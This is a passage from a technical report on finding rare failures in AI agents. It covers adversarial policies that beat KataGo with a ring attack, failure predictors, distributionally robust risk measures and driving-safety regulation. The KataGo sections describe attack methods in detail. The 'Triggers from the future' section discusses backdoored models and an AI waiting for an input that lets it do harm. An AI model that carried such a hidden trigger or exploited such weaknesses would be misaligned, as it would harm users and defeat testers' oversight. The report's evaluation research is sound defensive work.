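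After N games without a catastrophe, the developer can only hope that the adversary is good enough that if it can't cause a catastrophe, the real world can't either. Christiano thinks the approach has serious problems and could not work on its own. So the guarantee remains an aim, and a tester can deliver only a record of how hard someone tried to cause a catastrophe.

Not every system needs a worst-case search. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) separates high-stakes settings from low-stakes ones, where a few mistakes are acceptable and developers can keep training a system while people use it. Defenders of realistic search propose correcting the prior after release, which suits low-stakes settings because a developer can learn from mistakes such as a dropped pot that scalds nobody. Developers can't rely on this method for failures that must not happen even once.

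### How a poor player beat KataGo

The best evidence that such failures are real comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones and capture their opponent's by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learned by playing against itself, and its training took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches. It plays about as well as a top-100 European player with no search, and much better than the best humans with 4,096 visits per move.

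In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat the Go program KataGo. In this report's terms, KataGo is the agent and its opponent is the scenario. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It started from random settings and played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to copy it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues therefore had to be able to run the network on any position, but they did not need to see its weights.

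Wang and colleagues' first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

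They attacked the patched program in the same way, and the new adversary found a more serious weakness. It draws KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses one move before the capture. Training this adversary took 14 per cent as much compute as training KataGo. It also beat the original, unpatched KataGo, as follows.

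| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With only fifty games, the true rate at 10 million visits could be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent. More search helps KataGo, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer, so few people could use search as a defence.

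The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs, so a generator trained on ordinary games would almost never produce the positions in which the adversary wins. Reaching them requires one player to make moves that lose against anyone who notices the threat, and the other player to miss it. Competent humans would notice it, so a human who wants to win has no reason to play this way. In self-play, both sides choose moves that work against a strong all-round opponent, and the adversary's moves don't. Enthusiasts and professionals had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. A search for the most likely failure, with a prior learned from all those games, would have ranked the ring attack near the bottom, if it could find it at all.

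Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, then studied the adversary's games and learned to win the same way without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the team. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the ring attack against several of the best Go programs. As in the example of the tenant and the kitchen robot, these positions became more common because somebody had found the failure.

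Few real attackers will be able to practise as long as they like against a copy that never changes, as Wang and colleagues could. Their adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had not practised against. Those rates are low, but remarkable for a player that amateurs can beat. Someone who buys a kitchen robot also has a copy to practise on, but every attempt takes a real pot and several minutes.

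### Defending against the last attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for about half as long again, and it won 47 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, still using a ring.

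Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one of the others, an adversary and KataGo took turns to train against each other for nine rounds. KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. New adversaries still beat every version:

| Defended program | New adversary's method | Win rate | Program's visits per move |
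|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Getting KataGo to give away stones | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Ring with a small group inside | 42% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Long ring, from a separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |

The adversary in the first row found a weakness unrelated to rings. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones in a line of play that relies on capturing one back, but the rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier board position. The remaining defence replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. Tseng and colleagues trained the first such program to reach professional level, but ring attacks beat it too. They suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because a program that only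 plays opponents that match it in strength and approach has little incentive to explore.

During the nine rounds, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat its training adversary in more than 95 per cent of games. It then lost to rings of a slightly different size or shape, which are no harder for a human to deal with. This weakens the case for adding each discovered failure to the records and training on it, because a good score on those failures is little evidence of how the agent will do against the next attempt.

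With the defences, attackers win less often when KataGo searches deeply, and each win takes more computing power. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more training of this kind would make attacks on KataGo take an impractical amount of computing power. They also accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, though they chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to beat. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind much of this work, raises a wider possibility in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), that worst-case performance will keep lagging behind average performance as systems improve. KataGo had this gap even though its average play was far better than any human's.

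### Learning where an agent fails

Random testing misses failures that occur under ordinary conditions, without any attacker. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell in about one of every 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 10,000 random episodes would have a 91 per cent chance of seeing no fall.

The researchers trained a predictor to estimate, from the starting conditions, how likely the agent is to fail. The finished agent fails too rarely to supply enough examples, so they used existing records from earlier in its training, when it failed often. For each training episode, the predictor learns from the starting conditions, whether the agent failed, and how far its training had progressed. To find a failure in the finished agent, the researchers draw a batch of starting conditions, run the agent only on the one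 with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeat until the agent fails.

| | Random testing | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: episodes to find a collision with a wall | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: episodes to find a fall | 110,000 | 33 |

These figures are medians over five agents. Retesting the humanoid on the conditions in which it had fallen during training took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, so the predictor had learned something more general than a list of past falls.

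The method assumes that the finished agent's failures are related to its earlier ones. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor is not enough if the two look nothing alike. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tested the method independently on a simulated car learning to brake. Over ten searches, it took an average of 24 episodes to find a failure, compared with 30,298 for random testing. But its performance varied widely depending on how training had gone. An agent's skill doesn't improve steadily, so its earlier failures can be a poor guide to those that remain. Vardhan and Sztipanovits reduced the average to 6 episodes by fitting a distribution to the known failures and sampling new scenarios from it. Their method can also include examples from experts and real-world operation, so it depends less on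 the agent's own history, but it still depends on failures that somebody has seen or thought of.

This evidence supports looking hard for failures, but it doesn't quite support counting unlikely ones. Every starting condition that Uesato and colleagues tested came from the distribution they had fixed at the outset, and the predictor only changed the order in which they tried them. They also use the predictor to estimate P_fail, by drawing scenarios from

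q(x) ∝ √f(x) × p(x),

where f(x) is the predicted chance of failure, and then correcting for the bias as in ordinary importance sampling. A poor predictor makes the estimate slower to settle but not wrong, as long as f(x) never falls to zero where the agent can fail.

Vardhan and Sztipanovits defend limiting the search for failures to the training distribution because they think it unjustified to demand that a model work on a distribution it didn't see in training. That is a fair rule for judging whether the training succeeded. But a buyer whose stove is far from the sink needs to know whether the robot can work safely in her kitchen, and if it can't, somebody should find that out before she does.

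### Triggers from the future

Some scenarios can't be in the records because they depend on something that hasn't happened yet. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular feature, the trigger. Suppose the trigger is news of a real event that happens after testing ends. A generator trained on past text has never seen this news. The tester can have it invent headlines, but there are far too many possible headlines to try, and nobody can tell which ones will come true.

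The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* discusses a more general version of the problem. Suppose an AI system expects to eventually receive an input that would give it a good opportunity to do harm. Testers who don't know about that input, or can't construct it, can't check how the system will respond to it. For example, the input might be the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that the testers can write down but can't solve, though people probably will one day.

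Dropping the demand for realism doesn't solve this, because even an unrestricted search can only try inputs it can construct, and it can't construct this one. The argument is therefore a reason not to put too much trust in any search that finds no failures, whether or not it was limited to realistic inputs.

The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the chance of a catastrophe without finding an example of one. Suppose a system does something catastrophic only when 20 internal features are strongly active together, and each is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the chance of all 20 at once is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40, and no tester would ever see it. But if one cause switches on all 20, the chance is one in 100. The estimate is therefore useful only if the analyst understands how the features depend on one another. When the group described the idea, its experiments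 had not yet done better than importance sampling.

The estimate also needs a distribution of inputs, and the group suggests widening the training distribution by adding noise. In the limit, the noise makes every input equally likely, so the distribution covers every catastrophic input. However, the catastrophic inputs that noise produces may look nothing like the inputs the system will meet.

### If a search always finds something

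Lee and colleagues object that a search can nearly always find a failure, so finding one is uninformative. The Go results strengthen this objection, because every defended program that Tseng and colleagues tested lost to some new adversary. Knowing that an adversary can beat a program therefore doesn't distinguish the best-defended version from the worst.

One way to make the result informative is to search only for unacceptable failures and ignore ordinary ones. For example, a test of a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would count scalding someone as a failure, but not being slow, clumsy or confused. Many agents will fail somewhere, but we can reasonably hope that a good one will never fail unacceptably.

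Someone still has to decide which failures are unacceptable, and people who share the aim disagree. Christiano's example of a catastrophe is a car hitting a pedestrian. Alignment Research Center would call that undesirable, but reserves "catastrophe" for events such as the destruction of all life on Earth. Christiano's definition also requires the agent's observations to be plausible, so that we can fairly expect the agent to handle them. This condition excludes nonsense, but it requires the judgement about realism that the worst-case search was meant to avoid. Some testers prefer to make that judgement beforehand by writing down an ambiguity set, a range of distributions that deployment might follow.

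A tester can also require that each failure was avoidable, which rules out Lee and colleagues' swerving car. The ring attack easily meets this requirement, because a few words are enough to teach a novice to defend against it. Wang and colleagues apply a similar limit when they contrast their attack with one by Lan and colleagues, who got KataGo to play badly by adding two chosen moves to the board. The altered history made it look as if KataGo had just made a poor move, and anyone able to choose an opponent's moves could simply make that opponent resign.

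Christiano assumes that some way of acting never leads to catastrophe, whatever the world does. A commenter on his post pointed out that this is a strong assumption. If the judge looks only at outcomes, some environment will always produce a catastrophe whatever the agent does. The tester must then either limit what the environment can do or judge the agent's decisions instead of the results.

Avoidability can also mislead a tester who checks scenarios one at a time. Suppose the robot's camera shows a dark patch on the floor. In one kitchen the patch is a shadow, and the robot should keep walking quickly because the pot's handle is failing. In another it is a sleeping cat, and the robot should stop. Each accident is avoidable, but if the two kitchens look identical to the robot, it can't avoid both while carrying the pot. A robot that refused to lift pots would avoid both accidents but be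 useless, and less drastic attempts at robustness can also harm ordinary performance.

The most practical answer is to measure how much effort it takes to find a failure, rather than whether one exists. Evaluators can then rank two systems even when both eventually fail. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, paid contractors to find failures in a language-generation system that was supposed to avoid injuries in its text. After the system had trained on earlier attacks, the time needed to find a failure rose from 20 minutes to 44, or from 13 to 26 for contractors with a software tool to help them. Tseng and colleagues measure effort by the attacker's computing power. The separately trained adversary that beat the nine-round program needed less than 5 per cent of that program's training compute, so the defence looks easy to break.

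How quickly failures are found depends on who is looking and how. A better search method can reveal weaknesses in a system that seemed robust. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which uses quality-diversity search to find situations in which an opponent can exploit a game-playing agent, and needs no training run like the one against KataGo. The number of people looking also matters. If customers together spend 100 hours trying to break a product, raising the average time to find a failure from 20 minutes to 44 reduces the number they find from 300 to about 136, and a single failure may be enough to cause harm.

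Effort also measures only how hard a failure is to find the first time. The ring attack took more than 2,000 days of processor time to find, but Pelrine learned it by reading through game records, and others could then learn it from Pelrine. People can also run into a failure by accident, without any effort. A family whose stove is far from the sink will find the robot's weakness the first time somebody forgets to empty the pot.

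## The case for counting failures within a stated range of shifts

Before testing, a developer can write down how far she thinks deployment might depart from her test scenarios, then count a failure only if some departure within that range would make it common enough to matter. This lets her accept that past records are a poor guide to deployment without counting every failure a search finds. For the kitchen robot, she might allow for any mix of homes in which up to one in ten has a distant stove. In homes with a distant stove, the robot drops a full pot once in 100 meals, so in the worst mix it drops one once in 1,000 meals. If that is too often, she has to fix the failure, even though her records contain no such kitchen.

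People who favour this approach don't trust any single distribution, even one corrected with new data, but they still want to limit the search. Much depends on how the developer chooses the range, and choices that look technical can decide whether an off-support failure counts.

### The worst distribution in the set

The usual way to build an ambiguity set, the range of distributions that deployment might follow, is to start from the test distribution, P, and include every distribution Q that is close enough to it. The distributionally robust failure rate is then

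R(r) = sup { Q(F) : D(Q, P) ≤ r }.

Here Q(F) is the share of scenarios drawn from Q in which the agent fails, D measures how far Q is from P, and r is the radius of the set. The supremum, sup, is the highest failure rate that any Q in the set reaches or approaches. When r is zero, the set contains only P, and R is the ordinary failure probability. When r is large enough for the set to include every distribution, R is 100 per cent if the agent fails in even one scenario, which is how worst-case search treats a single failure.

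The idea comes from operations research, where people use it to make decisions, such as how to divide an investment, when they know the probabilities only roughly. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of the field, traces sets of distributions based on divergences to Ben-Tal and colleagues, and credits Bayraksan and Love with introducing them systematically. A divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same scenario. In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) based the set on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. They showed that, under mild assumptions, a computer can solve the resulting problems efficiently, in many cases as linear programs. A tester has a harder job in one respect, because nobody has a formula for the scenarios in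 which a robot fails, and she has to find them by searching.

### What each distance allows

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln( Q(x) / P(x) ).

If Q gives any weight to a scenario to which P gives none, the fraction is infinite and so is the divergence. Every distribution in a KL set is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to the one at its centre, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a later survey, notes. This means that anything with zero probability at the centre has zero probability throughout the set. So if P(F) = 0, then R(r) = 0 however large the radius r is.

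A failure with even a tiny probability under P fares very differently. The cheapest way to make failures more common is to scale up all of them by one factor and scale down all the successes by another, so the problem reduces to two outcomes, failure and success. Writing p for P(F) and q for the worst Q(F), we solve

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = r.

With p at one in a million and r at 0.1 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), q is about 1.2 per cent, roughly 12,000 times p. The radius is less extreme than this makes it sound, since it would let an event with a probability of 50 per cent rise to about 72 per cent.

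Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of scenarios. A limit of 0.01 lets Q take 1 per cent of the probability away from successes and put it anywhere the agent fails, including places P never reaches. The two measures give these worst failure rates:

| Failure rate under P | KL, radius 0.1 | Total variation, radius 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 2% |
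| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 1% |
| Zero | 0% | 1% |

The bottom two rows show the trouble with KL. No practical test could distinguish a failure rate of one in a billion from zero, yet the worst rate is 0.7 per cent for the first and zero for the second. Even a failure with probability 10^−100 would have a worst rate of about 0.045 per cent. The distant stove's inclusion can therefore depend on whether the generator adds random noise to its outputs, which a developer may have decided for programming convenience. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) calls KL the most prevalent divergence both in this field and in its extension to decisions made step by step.

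A KL set also adds less to a test than it seems to. According to the 2024 survey, Hu and Hong showed in 2013 that applying a probability limit to every distribution Q in a KL set is equivalent to applying a stricter limit to the central distribution P alone. With a radius of 0.1, for example, limiting the robot's failures to 1 per cent of scenarios under every Q is the same as limiting them to one in six million under P. The developer needs far more test runs, or importance sampling, but still tests in the same kitchens as before.

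Total variation does bring in new kitchens, but it treats them all the same. Unlike KL, it can "pop" a scenario, Bayraksan and Love's term for giving probability to one that had none. Suppose one robot drops the pot only when the stove is on the ceiling, and another drops it whenever the stove is slightly further away than in the records. If neither ever fails in the test scenarios, both have a worst failure rate of exactly 1 per cent. Since a search can nearly always find a failure somewhere, almost every robot will get the same mark.

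The Wasserstein distance avoids this because it accounts for how different two scenarios are. If P is a pile of earth that we have to reshape into Q, the distance is the least work required, where work is the amount of earth moved multiplied by how far it travels. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and every test scenario lies at least 10 units from the nearest failure. Moving a share s of the probability into F takes at least 10s of work, so s can be at most 1 per cent. If the nearest failure is 100 units away, the limit is 0.1 per cent, and if it is half a unit away, the limit is 20 per cent. The tester therefore knows to look for the failures closest to the scenarios she has already tested, and a robot gets a better mark if its failures are further away.

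She still has to define a unit. If one unit is a metre of stove distance and the robot fails one metre beyond the test kitchens, a budget of 0.1 allows a failure rate of up to 10 per cent. If she switches to centimetres but leaves the budget at 0.1, it allows only up to 0.1 per cent. She also has to decide how many metres of stove distance are equivalent to a litre of water left in the pot, a choice that no theorem determines.

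Even a small budget can allow some probability to move a long way. Moving one-thousandth of the probability 100 units uses only 0.1 of the budget, so the set contains a few very strange scenarios. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) treats this as a limitation of the ordinary type-1 version and contrasts it with a type-∞ version, which limits the longest move instead of the average one. With a limit of 0.1, a failure 10 units away gets no probability. A developer who wants to leave out the ceiling stove could therefore choose type-∞, but this would also exclude the distant stove unless she set the limit large enough to reach it.

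### A radius or a list

The kitchen robot shows that a single radius can be too small to include the actual shift and still overstate the failure rate. Under the developer's original prior, the chance of a distant stove was one in ten million, but she sold the robot in a region where 5 per cent of homes have one. That shift has a KL divergence of about 0.61 nats, so a set with a radius of 0.1 doesn't contain it. Yet the worst failure rate in the set, 0.7 per cent, is about 14 times the region's true rate of one dropped pot in 2,000 meals.

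This happens because the worst Q uses its budget only to raise the probability of meals at which the robot drops the pot, not of all meals cooked on distant stoves, most of which end safely. So the set leaves out the change that will happen and includes a worse one that almost certainly won't.

The developer can avoid this by naming the quantities that may change and holding the rest fixed, as in the opening example. The share of homes with a distant stove may vary from zero to one in ten, while the chance of an accident in such a home stays at one in 100. If she thinks users in the new region may be more forgetful, she can let that chance rise to one in 20, which makes the worst rate one meal in 200. A buyer can understand these figures, and they can be checked with a survey. But this method leaves out any change that nobody thought to list, whereas a radius gives such changes some weight,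 provided that the distance measure allows them any probability.

For agents that act over many steps, the tester must also decide whether to set the range of shifts for the whole run or for the probabilities at each step. If she allows 0.1 nats at each of ten steps, deployment may differ by up to 1 nat over the run. A failure with a probability of one in a million could then become as common as 9.5 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent if she allowed 0.1 nats for the whole run.

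### Limits that engineers write down

People who build driverless cars already use a list of this kind, called the operational design domain. The International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines it as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". These conditions may concern place, time, weather or the car itself. For the kitchen robot, the domain might be limited to stoves within two metres of the sink and pots holding no more than three litres.

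UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for cars that keep themselves in lane, wrote such a domain into law. According to the text reproduced by MarkLines, an information service for the car industry, drivers may switch the system on only where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a barrier separates oncoming traffic. The original text also limited the system's speed to 60 km/h. A crash involving a cyclist on a village street would therefore be weak evidence about whether the system met its specification.

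ISO 21448 covers harm a car causes while working as specified, for instance because it fails to recognise something on the road. The preliminary edition, ISO (2019), sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are safe and whether they are known, and the current edition keeps these areas. Developers should reduce the known unsafe area to an acceptable level by improving the system or restricting its use, as Waymo did when it limited its operating conditions after a flood. Under the 2019 edition, developers aim to shrink the unknown unsafe area "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort".

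For the kitchen robot, this would require the developer to take the unrestricted search seriously. The distant stove belonged to the unknown unsafe area until that search ran. Once the robot has dropped a pot in simulation, the scenario is known, and she has to evaluate its risk even if her generator would never have produced it. She may find that such kitchens are so rare that the risk is acceptable, because the standard requires only that the probability of meeting unsafe scenarios be sufficiently low.

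The developer can't settle the matter by printing "stove within two metres" in the manual, either. ISO counts a driver switching on an automated system outside its domain as an example of misuse, and the standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. By the same reasoning, if people with large kitchens will foreseeably buy the robot and ignore the manual, the robot needs to measure the distance and refuse the pot, or the developer needs to prevent the accident some other way.

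The tenant who wants compensation is harder to classify. ISO's definition of misuse leaves out use intended to cause harm. The standard also excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, as well as cybersecurity threats, and refers attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434. But the tenant hasn't broken into any software. He has only put a pot stand at the far end of the room, which an innocent user might also do. A developer who divides her work along these lines could find that neither her safety team nor her security team has tested for this trick.

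### Foreseeable and preventable

Regulators usually express the range of shifts in a phrase. For example, paragraph 5.1.1 of UN Regulation 157, as published by the legal research service Lexploria, requires that the activated system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". "Preventable" refers to feasibility, which SaFeR builds into its search for crashes, while "foreseeable" refers to which scenarios the manufacturer should have considered.

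Preventability can be calculated. For three types of motorway event, the regulation supplies two driver models, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre examines in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*. The models separate the scenarios in which the automated car is expected to avoid an accident from those in which it isn't. A driver model can be used to calculate whether braking in time was possible when another car cut in, but not to determine whether the manufacturer should expect a mattress in the road.

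The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle legislation, lists them as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, because the forum put the same requirements into two international agreements. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said they would take effect in "roughly one month", but The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that an official of the responsible working party told AFP he expected them to take effect in January 2027.

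Under these rules, manufacturers have to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, and they have to monitor it continuously once it is on the road. According to the law firm Sidley's summary of a draft, they must also describe the operational design domain, including its geographic limits, types of road, weather, lighting and other road users. So the manufacturer writes this list of conditions, and the authorities can ask whether it is adequate.

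The EU AI Act applies the same idea to users. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the system's intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of intended use. Unlike ISO's definition, the Act's does not exclude misuse by people who mean harm. A separate article requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their vulnerabilities.

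None of these phrases depends on a generator's support. Anyone who thinks for a minute can foresee a large kitchen, a forgetful cook or a driver who ignores the manual, whether or not they appear in the training data. This is an advantage over the KL set, which gives a scenario no weight if P gives it none. The disadvantage is that two reasonable people can disagree about whether the words cover a particular kitchen.

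### Who chooses the range

The obvious worry is that a developer will choose a range within which her robot does well. Statistics offers one way to take the choice out of her hands. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) describes how to set the radius so that the ambiguity set is a confidence set, which contains the true distribution with, say, 95 per cent probability when the sample is large. For KL, the radius is

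r = χ² / (2n),

where n is the sample size and χ² comes from a standard table. If the developer surveys 300 kitchens and sorts them into ten types, χ² is about 16.9 and the radius is 0.028. With 30,000 kitchens, it is 0.00028.

This protects her against an unlucky sample but not against a change in conditions. The radius shrinks as she surveys more kitchens in her home region, so after a large survey the method allows for almost no shift, even if she then starts selling abroad. And if none of her 300 kitchens has a distant stove, a KL set around the survey results gives that type of kitchen zero probability at any radius.

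Someone therefore has to use judgement. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts", but this definition doesn't explain how society should make that decision. In practice, regulators and manufacturers will share the work, and countries may set different limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) includes a session report in which China's representative described a national rule that builds on the global draft with more detailed provisions.

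Defenders reply that every test involves this judgement. A developer who searches only within her generator has chosen a range too, but she may not know what it is. If she writes it down, other people can object to it or ask for more than one range. The 2019 review describes a proposal by Ben-Tal and colleagues, who disliked that every member of an ambiguity set counts equally and everything outside it counts for nothing. They use a series of nested sets, each with its own limit on the loss. For the robot, the limit might be one dropped pot in a million meals under P, one in 10,000 under a modest shift, and one in 1,000 under a severe one. The developer still has to choose the numbers, but a failure just beyond one boundary is no longer ignored.

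A developer needs a separate range for deliberate attackers. A radius meant for changing habits and new kitchens is far too small for someone who causes the failure every time. If a failure has a probability of one in a million under P, moving all the probability onto it takes a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, 138 times the radius in the worked example. The developer could raise the radius to 13.8, but she would then have to treat every ordinary family as if it were trying to cause failures.

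For an attacker, it makes more sense to measure distance by the money and effort needed to turn an ordinary kitchen into a dangerous one. The tenant's trick of moving a pot stand takes almost none of either, so it falls within even the smallest range. Rewiring the robot's arm takes much more and may fall outside the range. This measure follows the advice of Gilmer and colleagues to state what an attacker wants, knows and can do. This approach still requires the developer to have thought of the pot stand, or to have run a search that found it.

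### Judging the list after an accident

After somebody has been scalded, a court judges in hindsight whether the accident was "reasonably foreseeable", and people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The court will hear that many kitchens have a stove four metres from the sink and that cooks forget things, and it may wonder how anyone could have missed the danger. It will hear about only that one danger, but before the accident the developer had hundreds of equally ordinary conditions to consider, such as sloping floors, loose lids, steam on the camera and dogs. If she had 500 to test at a day each, testing them all would have taken two years of working days.

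If a court decides in hindsight what the stated range covered, the range gives the developer no protection, because whatever happened will be judged to have been inside it. Defenders of the approach therefore want her to date the list of shifts and record her reasons before release. Suppose she measured 300 kitchens, found no stove more than 2.4 metres from the sink, and set the limit at three metres. A court can then decide whether 300 kitchens were enough, and whether they came from the region where she meant to sell, without referring to the accident.

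A developer who runs an unrestricted search and finds forty dropped pots has proof in her own files that she foresaw the accident. A rival who searched only her generator's usual range has no such record, and can say in good faith that the accident never occurred to her. If courts consider only what each developer knew, they will reward the rival for not searching more widely.

ISO 21448 partly corrects this by making the evaluation of unknown scenarios part of the developer's work. The rival then has to explain why she searched so narrowly. People can still disagree about what counts as "an acceptable level of effort", but evaluators can at least compare the hours and computing power that two developers spent searching.

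Reports from use should also add to the list, because once a dropped pot has been reported, another is foreseeable. According to Sidley's summary, the draft global rules require manufacturers to investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to refine their account of the hazards.

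## How much of what agents meet in deployment lies outside the generator

The three positions would disagree much less if generators could produce everything that agents meet in deployment. The developer could then keep her search realistic and still find the distant stove, and she would need a worst-case search mainly for people like the tenant. How close generators come to this has changed as the models have grown, and it also depends on how much of the world the test treats as part of the scenario.

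### What older generators left out

Bau and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, studied a GAN trained on photographs of churches. They used a program to label the objects in the training photographs and the generated pictures, then compared the area each kind of object covered. People, cars and fences covered less area in the generated pictures. To the researchers' surprise, the GAN left objects out of otherwise good pictures of churches instead of drawing them as smudges or noise. A later survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), repeats the finding that GANs tend to omit a class of object rather than draw it badly.

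A tester who looks through the output will therefore see nothing wrong. The Overcooked kitchens that had no pot failed a check because nobody could cook in them. But a street without pedestrians passes any check of whether the task can be done, and a driverless car will probably do well on it.

*On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) traces part of the problem to how GANs learn. Let P be the distribution of recorded kitchens and G the distribution of generated ones. Many other generators learn by maximum likelihood, giving the recorded examples as much probability as possible, which amounts to minimizing KL(P‖G). GAN training may come closer to minimizing KL(G‖P).

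KL divergence depends heavily on the order of the two distributions. Suppose one recorded kitchen in twenty has a distant stove, and the generator never produces one but produces all other kitchens in the right proportions. KL(G‖P) is then ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05 nats, while KL(P‖G) is infinite. Even if the generator produces a distant stove once in a million kitchens, KL(P‖G) is about 0.49 nats, nearly ten times KL(G‖P). The second network in a GAN, which judges the examples, may not correct the omission, because a network of practical size cannot in general detect that some kinds of example are missing.

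Maximum likelihood training therefore pushes a generator strongly to keep whatever is in the records, but neither kind of training pushes it to include a stove that the records never contained. Bau and colleagues' method would not reveal that omission, because it compares the output with the training data. Many current video generators are trained to remove noise, without a second network trained to detect fakes, so we can't assume that they drop pedestrians as the church GAN did without repeating the count on them.

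### When unfamiliar data looks likely

Suppose the kitchen robot goes on sale and sends back a picture of each new kitchen. If the generator can calculate a probability for any picture, the developer might treat low-probability kitchens as off-support and high-probability ones as covered.

Nalisnick and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that this alarm can fail to go off when it should. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers from SVHN than to CIFAR-10 pictures. For one family of models, they showed that this would happen whatever parameter values training produced. They suspected that the models were picking up low-level pixel statistics rather than what the pictures showed.

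According to *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), the models are especially likely to assign too high a likelihood to unfamiliar data when it is simpler than their training data. A kitchen with a long, bare worktop between the sink and the stove is a simpler picture than a cluttered one, so the developer's generator might rate this dangerous kitchen as more likely than most of those in the records.

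Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a better test for unfamiliar inputs. Their reasoning is the same as in Theis's coin example, where all heads is the most probable sequence but looks nothing like a sample. The test therefore checks whether an input's likelihood is close to that of ordinary data, and flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. This caught several of the difficult cases from the earlier study. But the test needs a model whose likelihood can at least be approximated, which makes it hard to use with GANs, and it will still pass a strange kitchen whose likelihood happens to fall in the usual range. It gives good evidence that a kitchen it flags is unfamiliar, but only weak evidence that the generator covers a kitchen that passes.

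### Generators that learn from web-scale video

These results came from models trained on narrow collections, such as pictures of churches or small pictures of animals. Developers now hope that hugely varied training video will include nearly everything, even things their own machines have never encountered.

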